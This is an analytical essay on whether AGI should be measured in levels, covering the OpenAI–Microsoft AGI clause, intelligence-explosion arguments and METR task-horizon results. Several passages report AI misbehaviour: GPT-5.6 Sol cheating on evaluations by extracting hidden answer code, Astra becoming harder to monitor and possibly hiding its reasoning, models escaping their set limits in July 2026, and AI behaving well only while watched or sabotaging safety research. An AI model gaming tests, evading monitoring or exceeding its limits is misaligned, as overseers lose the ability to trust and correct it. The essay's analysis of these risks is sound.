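In 2023 the paper's example of an agent was an autonomous personal assistant, which it listed as "not yet unlocked". Three years later, in a video demonstration that Fried describes, Astra searched for food and booked a tennis court while it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game. The video suggests that developers are handing over this kind of work without waiting for anyone to establish that a system is Exceptional, though it was made by the company that sells the model and doesn't prove full autonomy.

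### Is there a natural line?

If ability grows smoothly, then any line between AGI and everything before it is a convention, like the legal age of adulthood. Morris and colleagues don't make this argument outright, but it fits the views of at least one of them. Shane Legg had earlier helped devise a formal measure of intelligence that gives every system a number, which can rise gradually without passing any special point.

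The premise might be false, because AI could improve smoothly and still reach a threshold where it changes abruptly, as water does when it boils at 100°C. Morris and colleagues say that the rate of progress between levels may be nonlinear, and that the ability to learn new skills may particularly speed up progress to the next level. A system that could improve its successors without human help might speed it up far more. That would be a threshold nobody had chosen, and it would be reasonable to watch for it above all others. But it might not be the point at which AI matches humans. A system might become good enough at AI research to improve its successors while it was still bad at comforting a friend, or it might beat most people at most things and still be unable to run a research programme.

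So far, AI seems to be taking over the work of AI development fairly gradually. OpenAI said that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. That puts AI in charge of one more part of the process, while people remain in charge of others. A gradual start is weak evidence about what comes later, since gradual change can lead to sudden change.

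If progress is smooth, there may be no true moment when AGI arrives. But smoothness doesn't justify levels in particular, because the 90th percentile is as much a convention as "human-level" is. Someone who relied only on continuity would drop the five levels and publish the percentiles. The drawbacks of dividing a smooth quantity into steps are a serious objection to the scale.

A threshold set by convention can work well. The age of adulthood does, because everyone in a country uses the same number and birth certificates show who has reached it. AGI has had no agreed threshold and no comparable way to show that a system has reached one.

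### Feedback on the way

Developers aiming at a distant endpoint learn very little from being told each year that they haven't reached it. With stages, they can test a safeguard on a Competent system, find out that it fails and repair it before anyone builds an Expert one. Constantin reported in November 2026 that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed putting safeguards in place before each step up in superintelligence. Laboratories can do this only if they can tell where one step ends and whether the safeguards work there.

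OpenAI has also set a goal with a date but no definition. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and that they would "define what that means" at that point. Without a definition, nobody can tell in 2027 whether the company is on course.

A stage without a test gives no feedback either, and Morris and colleagues left the tests for later. This weakness is due more to unfinished work than to a flaw in the idea of stages.

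A harder problem is that a good result at one stage may be weak evidence about the next. A system weaker than its overseers may behave well because they would catch it if it didn't, so its behavior doesn't show what it would do once it could outwit them. Fried reports that when OpenAI tested whether Astra could evade its overseers, the model was harder to monitor than earlier ones. OpenAI thought Astra still had trouble hiding its reasoning on complex tasks, but called the decline in its ability to monitor the model serious.

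If this continues, the checks will become less reliable as the stakes rise, and the stages near the top will give the worst feedback. We should therefore be cautious about promises to add safeguards step by step. But this doesn't justify preferring an endpoint, because people who wait for the endpoint get no feedback until they reach it and then have to rely on the same weak checks.

### The AGI clause

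For nearly seven years, money and rights in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on whether AGI had arrived. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces these terms through the companies' own statements.

On July 22, 2019, OpenAI announced that Microsoft was investing in it. OpenAI needed a lot of capital for computing power, and it worried that building a product to pay for this would change its focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The deal would not cover AGI. The contract later became public as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which is nearly identical to the one in OpenAI's charter.

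VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's six-member nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this arrangement in 2019 because people in the industry thought of AGI as a fantasy.

AGI stopped looking like a fantasy. Microsoft later invested about $13 billion, according to public disclosures cited in Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*, and built products such as its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models. The two companies now had opposite interests in how AGI was defined, because OpenAI could free itself from much of the deal by declaring AGI, and Microsoft would then lose access.

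In December 2024, The Information reported a more exact test, in a passage that Willison quotes. It said that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. According to documents OpenAI gave investors, that total was about $100 billion.

This makes sense as a bargain, because the investors would lose their claim on the technology only once it could earn enough to pay them everything OpenAI had promised. But it is a very strange definition of AGI, because profits depend on prices, competitors and the cost of computing as well as on intelligence. A narrow program that discovered a few very popular drugs might earn $100 billion under patent, while a general system that outperformed every expert alive might earn almost nothing if several rivals sold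 equally good ones at cost. The reported wording also required only the ability to generate the profits, so the companies could still have disagreed about whether a system could earn that much before it had done so.

On October 28, 2025, the companies announced a new agreement. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). Under the old deal, a declaration by OpenAI would have been enough to end Microsoft's access, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

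The panel kept one party from judging its own case, but it didn't settle what the judges should look for. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the companies hadn't said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. In a joint podcast, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made it clear that they had no shared definition or timeline. A few months earlier, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term".

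The October agreement also reduced how much depended on AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. But Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, reportedly about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, would last only until AGI.

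On February 27, 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same. On April 27, Microsoft (2026) announced terms that no longer mentioned AGI.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
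| Exclusivity of those rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap |

The announcement said that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but didn't explicitly say that the clause had ended. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* calls this an apparent reference to the AGI clause, and Willison concludes that the clause is dead. At the launch of Astra in September, a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. According to an account that Siegler quotes, Brockman confirmed that the term no longer had a contractual trigger.

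Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, with exclusivity and around a fifth of OpenAI's revenue at stake. Those terms no longer applied by September, so Brockman could welcome reporters to "the AGI era" without any of those consequences.

### Would a level have worked better?

The companies tried defining AGI by a sentence from a charter, a profit figure and a panel's decision, then stopped using it as a contract trigger. This is good evidence that a vague endpoint makes a bad contract term, especially when one party gains from saying it has arrived. It doesn't show that AGI is impossible to recognize, because no panel ever ruled on it. The definition also may not have been the reason for the change. The April announcement cites simplicity, flexibility and certainty, and the new terms also let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider.

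A single level named in a contract works just like an endpoint. Suppose the 2019 agreement had said that Microsoft's rights would end at Exceptional AGI. The lawyers would have had a percentile, which is better than "most economically valuable work", but they would still have had to agree on the tasks, the people to test and the share of tasks a system must pass. OpenAI would have argued for a lenient rule and Microsoft for a strict one.

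Several levels might have worked better because each decision would have mattered less. If OpenAI's payments had started at 20% of revenue and fallen by five percentage points at each of four levels, the companies could have had four disputes instead of one, but with only a quarter of the payments at stake in each. They would also have learned from an early ruling how the tests worked before the later tests came up. This is the best argument for levels in this story, but it is hypothetical because the companies didn't try them.

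They chose dates instead, and for payments this is probably the best solution, since a date like 2030 doesn't require anyone to judge an AI system. But the clause was originally also meant to keep a company like Microsoft from misusing a machine as capable as a human. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 however capable the models become, so any protection against misuse has to come from rules based on what the models can do.

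## What is lost when progress is cut into levels?

If a level lasts long enough, it gives people a chance to prepare for the next one. A law that takes a year to pass would come too late for a level that lasts a month. One of the oldest arguments about advanced AI implies that the levels near the top may go by that fast.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Good was a statistician, and his argument has four steps:

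1. People build such a machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is better at it than any person.
3. It can therefore design a better machine than people can. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one better than itself.
4. The second machine can do the same, and so can the third.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make. He added the condition, quoted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought someone would probably build it before the end of the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that doesn't refute the four steps.

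*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) divides the argument for an intelligence explosion into three stages. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is about as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argues that each stage will lead to the next within decades, unless a "defeater" such as a war or a decision to stop prevents it. AI+ is close to ASI on the Levels scale, so the scale ends roughly where the explosion begins. A system barely better than the best humans and an AI++ system would both count as ASI.

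The weak point is step 4, because a machine can be better at design than its designer without being much better or much faster. Suppose the first new machine gains 10 points on some scale of intelligence, the next gains 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Suppose instead that the gains stay the same size and the time between them halves, as in an example that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996 and later marked obsolete. If the first gain takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months, the infinite series fits into four years. Both cases satisfy Good's four steps, but only the second is an explosion. As Chalmers says, physical limits would intervene long before the series was complete.

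*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, presents a simple model that separates the two cases. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to

*A*<sup>*λ* − *β*</sup>,

where *λ* measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *λ* is larger than *β*, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress explodes. If *λ* is smaller, every improvement lowers the growth rate, even though the software keeps getting better.

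The best data come from computer chess, where researchers estimated the ratio *λ*/*β* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That suggests no explosion, though a ratio slightly above 1 is still possible. In four other areas of software the median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model leaves out experiments, which take computing time however clever the researcher is, so it is too favourable to an explosion. It also holds the stock of computers fixed, which has the opposite effect.

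Good's argument shows that an explosion is possible, but the measurements don't yet show whether to expect one. Even an explosion in AI research might not extend to every other ability. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating this research is not sufficient for superintelligence. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how progress might be slowed because some systems, such as self-driving cars, have to learn from real-world failures, which take time to collect.

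### Smooth in research, sudden in time

The DeepMind researchers base their safety plan on what they call approximate continuity. They expect general capabilities to grow fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. In *Import AI 407*, Clark summarises this as "locally continuous" development, without massive jumps from one system to the next.

Their evidence is decent. Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve, because a breakthrough on one part of a problem leaves the other parts as bottlenecks. In one study, researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power the model needed. Another study extrapolated scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, but its errors were as large as 20 percentage points.

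Individual skills are less predictable. DeepMind's researchers found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in a single step. One was GPT-3's performance on a set of mathematical word problems. That step was a more than tenfold increase in computing power, so a developer who tested models in between might have seen the skill coming. Some apparent jumps also come from the scoring, because steady improvement looks like sudden success on a test that gives no credit for almost correct answers. But the researchers admit that people often care about such all-or-nothing scores, since a program that is almost correct may not run.

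This paper is compatible with Good. It assumes that AI capabilities improve approximately continuously with the amount of research, but doesn't assume the same for calendar time. According to the paper, if AI reaches expert level at machine-learning research, there is a significant chance of a large jump in capability over a short time, because the amount of research would increase sharply.

Suppose human researchers need two years to reach a level. If AI makes the work 20 times faster, reaching it takes about five weeks. A laboratory that ran a test after every fixed amount of research would see nothing unusual, but a parliament would see a jump because it follows progress by the calendar.

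DeepMind's answer is to speed up safety research with AI as well. The researchers expect this to keep pace for a while, since safety and capability work share many tasks, such as running experiments and preparing data, but they say it is hard to predict whether this will last. This approach also requires people to trust the systems that do the safety research, and the researchers concede that misaligned systems could sabotage it in ways that are hard to detect. It also does little for legislatures and courts, which can't work 20 times faster. Levels could therefore stop being useful to regulators while they still help laboratories.

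### The step nobody can rehearse

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a different objection in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their objection would apply even if each level lasted ten years. They argue that before some point, an AI isn't powerful enough to kill everyone, so people can test it, see it fail and try again. After that point, a failure kills the people who would have learned from it. A method of preventing misalignment therefore has to work in conditions where nobody could have tested it.

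Their example is a co-worker called Bob, whom you are thinking of making the dictator of your country. You first make him the pretend dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. He behaves well, but he knows the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up, so you learn little about what he will do with a real army. You could try to fool an AI into believing it has real power, but an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than the one you are worried about.

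Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) gives examples of gradual processes that still allowed only one try, in response to the argument that AI improves gradually and so there will be many steps between harmless and lethal. NASA's Mars Observer travelled for 330 days, and NASA had earlier probes to learn from. Engineers lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapours had slowly leaked into the feed lines and exploded. France learned a lot from the First World War and spent years fortifying its borders afterwards. But German troops came through the forested Ardennes, where the French expected any attack to be slow, and France had no second chance to build the line.

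The best argument against I. J. Good's intellectual heirs comes from an alignment researcher in the online debate under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The researcher argues that Bob, the AI in the example, would in reality be an intern, then a manager, then perhaps the mayor of a real town, and that each new Bob would be a slightly different system. The disaster would come as a surprise only if every Bob hid his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thinks we would be much more likely to see failures of growing size, and that if catastrophe still followed, it would be because we "had many shots and missed them all".

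Another participant replied that success with one set of problems, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules, may not extend to a model that could take over. Everyone in the exchange accepts that conditions will change, and the crux seems to be whether the change will matter. One of them points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so the Before-and-After argument can't settle the question by itself.

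Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They have a stake, since critics say their company's work will destroy the world, but the complaint is reasonable. Lawfare's review says the book leaves three questions open, including what happens before the first superhuman system. Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that the last step is untested, but they need more evidence to show that it will probably fail.

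### What would separate the two views?

The dispute about speed is the easier one to investigate. As AI does more of the research, developers can record how much improvement they get from each doubling of research effort. The time between levels will shrink if those gains stay steady as AI supplies more of the effort, but not if they fall or have to wait for chips and experiments. Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking both the automation of AI research and the frictions that could slow it, because nobody knows when those frictions will set in.

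Good behaviour is poor evidence on the other dispute, because both sides expect it from a system that can't win. Researchers could get better evidence by predicting, before training, how well an alignment method will work on a stronger model with more freedom to misbehave. A long run of correct predictions would favour the people who expect to learn along the way. If a method worked for five generations and then suddenly failed on the sixth, that would favour Yudkowsky and Soares.

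The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 was a visible failure that gave people a warning well short of catastrophe. It fits the prediction of many failed attempts, but we can't infer from it whether a more capable system would have waited.

None of this would reproduce the final step, so some uncertainty would remain after any amount of testing. For the Levels scale, this means the most important boundary is the one beyond which people can't recover from a mistake. It needn't coincide with ASI, since a system might cross it with just one dangerous skill.

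### Small steps and moving standards

People who expect many warnings still need to show why anyone would act on them. The alignment researcher who expects visible failures concedes that people might explain them away. Others in the same discussion think people already do this, and that developers patch each failure without fixing the underlying problem.

Small steps make it easier to accept a large risk. Suppose a company releases 20 upgrades, and each adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a serious accident, starting from zero. A committee that compares each upgrade only with the version before it sees the same small increase every time and approves all 20. The yearly risk is then 10%, which the committee might never have accepted all at once. If it had set a limit of 3% in advance, it would have rejected the seventh upgrade.

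A red line around AGI makes protest easier, at least in theory, because people can object to AGI as a whole, whereas levels offer no single moment to protest. But the small steps exist whether or not anyone numbers them. Companies release new versions every few months, and most people couldn't say what changed between two of them. A five-level scale groups many of those releases into a few larger changes, which gives people more to object to than a version number does.

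Levels can also carry stop conditions, which are rules fixed in advance that forbid the next step until developers have met some requirement. The committee's 3% limit is one example. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published at about the same time as the Levels paper, pairs levels of danger with containment measures. Morris and colleagues mention the policy with approval, but they list risks without attaching stop conditions to their own levels.

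One participant in the debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposed that before developers advance the frontier, they should get today's models to almost never fail on problems they can already handle. The models should almost never delete a user's code, lie in their written reasoning or refuse a proper request. This would at least test the claim that developers can keep such problems under control. Another participant warned that it could backfire, because a team trying to bring the number of failures towards zero will see every reduction as progress, even if the underlying cause remains.

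A stop condition also has to apply early enough. If a company tests for a level only after training a model, it may find that it has already built what the rule was supposed to prevent. The DeepMind safety researchers say that the less predictable the improvements are, the wider the safety margin has to be. A sensible rule would therefore stop work some way below the dangerous level, even though many of the stops would look unnecessary.

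I think this answers the objection in principle. Levels don't have to dull people's judgement, and they can sharpen it when there is a fixed limit. But the improvement comes from the limit and from whoever can enforce it, and the Levels scale includes neither.

### How good is the comparison with driving?

The driving levels that Morris and colleagues took as their model, and credit with clearer discussion of policy and progress, come from SAE International, an engineering association. They divide the work between driver and car:

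| SAE level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Takes over when something goes wrong | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and car share | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Car | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | Car | Car | Driver, when the car signals | Limited conditions |
| 4 | Car | Car | Car | Limited conditions |
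| 5 | Car | Car | Car | Anywhere a person could drive |

At Level 3, unlike Level 2, the person behind the wheel may stop watching. Nothing in the table describes how well the car drives, so a Level 3 system that works only in slow motorway traffic may be much less capable than a Level 2 system that can handle city streets.

This made the levels useful for policy, because responsibility depends on who is supposed to be watching the road. In 2016 the American road safety regulator dropped its own scale and adopted SAE's, so engineers and officials could use the same terms. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe another possible benefit in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. If society sets standards of this kind around specific risks, people can see which values the standards protect.

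The levels have been less helpful as a picture of progress. Critics complain that the numbers look like steps every carmaker should take in order. Google tried a system that drove on motorways and relied on a person to take over, and found its test drivers napping or looking at their phones. It dropped that approach and concentrated on cars that need no driver. Level 3 can thus be harder to make safe than Level 4, because a person who has stopped paying attention must take over. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, proposed in 2023 to replace the numbers with plain descriptions, such as whether drivers can take their eyes off the road.

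Morris and colleagues' table of AI roles, from tool to agent, closely resembles the SAE table, since it also describes who does what. The warning about Level 3 also applies to AI. A person who checks an AI's work only when it prompts them for help may be a poor safeguard, and a company might do better to keep people fully involved or design the system not to need them.

Unlike the SAE levels, the five performance levels have to be measured. A manufacturer can decide that its car is Level 2 by requiring the driver to watch the road, but a company can show that its model is at the 90th percentile of skilled adults only by testing both the model and people, and the tests don't exist yet. The success of the SAE levels is therefore good evidence that a shared vocabulary for responsibility helps, but weak evidence that a scale of skill will.

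The performance levels are unevenly spaced, which a table with equal rows hides. Suppose a million people have some skill and their ability follows a bell curve. The 90th percentile is then about 1.3 standard deviations above the median, the 99th about 2.3, and the best of the million about 4.8. The step from Exceptional to Superhuman is about as large as the two steps below it combined, and on a task with no ceiling the top level covers an unlimited range of ability. These distances describe differences between people, and the effort needed to build a system that crosses them could be quite different. A single system can also be at different levels on different tasks.

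### Should AGI be the aim at all?

A ladder can be well made and lean against the wrong wall. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that this is the trouble with AGI. Their paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning a year after the Levels paper did, and it describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and assume that they share a goal.
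- Supercharging bad science: a vague claim is hard to test, so almost any result can seem to support it.
- Presuming value-neutrality: a choice about what society should want passes for a technical question.
- Goal lottery: money, fashion or luck selects the goal instead of merit.
- Generality debt: researchers call a system general and put off deciding what it is for.
- Normalized exclusion: the people a system will affect, and experts from other fields, have little say.

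They recommend specific goals, and many of them instead of one, chosen by a wider range of people. If the field must have a single overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that better definitions would solve most of these problems. They discuss the Levels scale as the leading attempt, and grant that it helps with the illusion of consensus because it separates disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. They also say they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. But they think people want AGI as a goal mainly because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word now carries too much hype for a careful definition to remove.

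Generality debt is the criticism that best fits the Levels scale. Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks for later, which is almost exactly what the term describes. In their defence, they did so partly to give other people a say, which is close to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend.

Defenders of AGI can also argue that pursuing generality has proved useful. DeepMind's safety paper describes a trend from systems that did one task to models that translate, write code and answer questions without special training for each. Researchers who had pursued those goals separately might have missed the method that worked for all of them. This is a strong argument about research strategy but a weaker reason to want AGI in particular, because the models that provide these benefits came long before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived.

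In its example of education, the paper cites an estimate that 57% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries couldn't read a simple text even before the COVID-19 pandemic, and suggests that AGI could give children personal tutoring. It also cites an experiment in which practice with GPT-4 improved people's performance on maths problems. If a 2023 model can already help, "teach these children to read" looks like a better goal than AGI, and researchers can check whether they have met it.

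A scale can be useful without being a goal, as when doctors measure patients' weight without trying to maximize it. The danger is that companies will treat each level as a prize, as they already do with benchmark scores, and naming the scale as a path to AGI encourages this.

### Does anything happen when a system reaches a level?

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb had unmistakably worked and it changed the world at once, whereas they expect AGI to have no clear threshold and no immediate effect.

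Kapoor and Narayanan's main reason is diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread because businesses had to develop products, retrain workers and reorganise, and governments had to change laws. A better model removes few of these obstacles. For example, they argue that however capable an AI is, it can't do the whole job of a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on people.

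They apply similar reasoning to danger, distinguishing a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is what people allow it to do. In their view, people can continue to give even very capable systems little power, so no level of capability marks the point at which humanity loses control.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nearly all of AI's effects come from deployment, which Morris and colleagues leave out of their ratings. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, replacing one milestone with five doesn't help, and an announcement of Expert AGI would be no more actionable than an announcement of AGI.

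The defenders' best answer is that capability still limits what can spread, since nobody can adopt a system that doesn't exist. Governments that know what is coming can also start sooner on the slow work of retraining and regulation. Falling costs won't retrain a workforce, but they remove one reason for delay. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

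The argument that slow diffusion will delay AI's effects is also much stronger for benefits than for harms. A hospital needs years to reorganise around a new technology, but a criminal can use a capable hacking program as soon as he has a target. The distinction between capability and power is less secure than it looked in 2025, because the limits people had set on the power of OpenAI's test models failed in July 2026.

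Kapoor and Narayanan still have the stronger argument about the economy as a whole. A business can't tell from a model's level when to replace its staff. But they went too far in saying that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses, since OpenAI's AGI clause with Microsoft was still in force in May 2025. That clause has since ended, which makes their claim closer to true.

They also make an exception for AI that improves itself without limit. They concede that it could bring sudden changes and say early warning systems for it are therefore important. But definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, and neither does the Levels scale, which combines skill in AI research with all other skills. Anyone worried about Good's intelligence explosion would learn more from a separate measure of what share of AI research AI can do.

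## How is progress along the path measured, and where do current systems stand?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, comes closest to measuring how much of AI research machines can do. It tests models mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and expresses their ability as a length of time. Its results can't show how well a model comforts a friend or follows a film, so other researchers have proposed broader tests based on human psychology. None of these tests assigns a system a level on the Levels of AGI scale, so anyone who wants to place GPT-6 Astra or its successors on it has to combine evidence from several of them.

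### How long a task can a model finish?

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it should complete half the time. "Length" here means how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length.
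2. It runs the model on each task six times.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

METR (2026) gives the formula behind the curve. The length of task at which a model succeeds with probability *p* is

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/*β*</sup>,

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For 80% reliability, the term in brackets is 1/4.

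METR's estimates for some leading models released between November 2025 and February 2026 were:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 h 57 min | 43 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 h 30 min | 47 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |

At 80% reliability the horizons are roughly five to ten times shorter than at 50%. The choice of reliability can also change which model ranks higher. Claude Opus 4.5 is well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 50%, but a minute behind it at 80%.

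The two figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that *β* is about 0.6. Extrapolating the same curve gives a horizon of about 20 seconds at 99% reliability. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. The 20-second estimate still shows why a model might be very useful to a programmer who can check the result at a glance, but not to a company that wants to leave it unsupervised.

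Horizons have grown quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR used an older set of tasks for those figures, so they are only roughly comparable with those for later models. When METR revised its tasks and analysis, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's measured horizon rose from 2 hours 53 minutes to 3 hours 57 minutes, although the model hadn't changed.

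A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. Models are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. On tasks of about two hours, for example, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, so someone who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour task" much sooner.

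METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Each has a clear goal, and a program can usually check the answer. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead.

People also fail more often at longer tasks, so one could instead define a model's horizon as the task length at which it becomes less reliable than a person. If both success rates fell equally steeply, a model that was ahead on short tasks would stay ahead at any length. In the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one participant thinks that by Claude 4.5, models' success rates had basically stopped falling more steeply than people's. The same results can therefore give a horizon of a few hours or an almost unlimited one, depending on whether models are compared with a fixed success rate or with people.

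### When the tasks run out

METR has had trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. In January 2026, it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks.

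Cheating made it hard to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and the estimate depended heavily on how it found and treated these attempts. Counting them as successes would credit the model with work it hadn't done, but treating them as failures might hide its ability to do the work honestly.

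In METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. By then, METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially.

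Models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, and it is much harder to check the answer to a question like which research direction to pursue.

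This matters for Good's intelligence explosion because research needs both kinds of ability. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study from earlier in November, which says AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Models can evidently speed up researchers who have good research judgement without having it themselves.

### Ten faculties and a human sample

Even a perfect time horizon would measure only a few kinds of work. For the rest, Burnell and colleagues start from what psychologists and neuroscientists know about the human mind. They divide it into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

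- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory, which includes forgetting outdated information
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

Testers would first give a system many tasks for each of the ten faculties. The tasks should isolate that faculty and vary in difficulty and format, and the developers shouldn't have seen them. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers would calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. The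 ten percentiles form its cognitive profile.

Most people are not above the median on all ten faculties, so a system that was would be more impressive than it sounds. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be only about one in 11.

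So far this is a plan for measurement, and Burnell and colleagues present three profiles of hypothetical systems. They say that good tests are particularly scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many existing tests of other abilities are public. They are working with academic researchers on unpublished tests. Someone still has to test the human sample and choose a formula for combining task results into one score for each faculty.

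Tools complicate testing. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. But a system that can search the web during a history test could score well by searching, even if its memory is poor.

Nobody yet knows how much a weak faculty matters in practice. A system that can't plan would presumably struggle with long projects, but Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to demonstrate such connections. Burnell and colleagues also leave out speed, creativity and a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks. A hospital choosing a system would want to know about at least its speed and tendencies.

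### The AGI score

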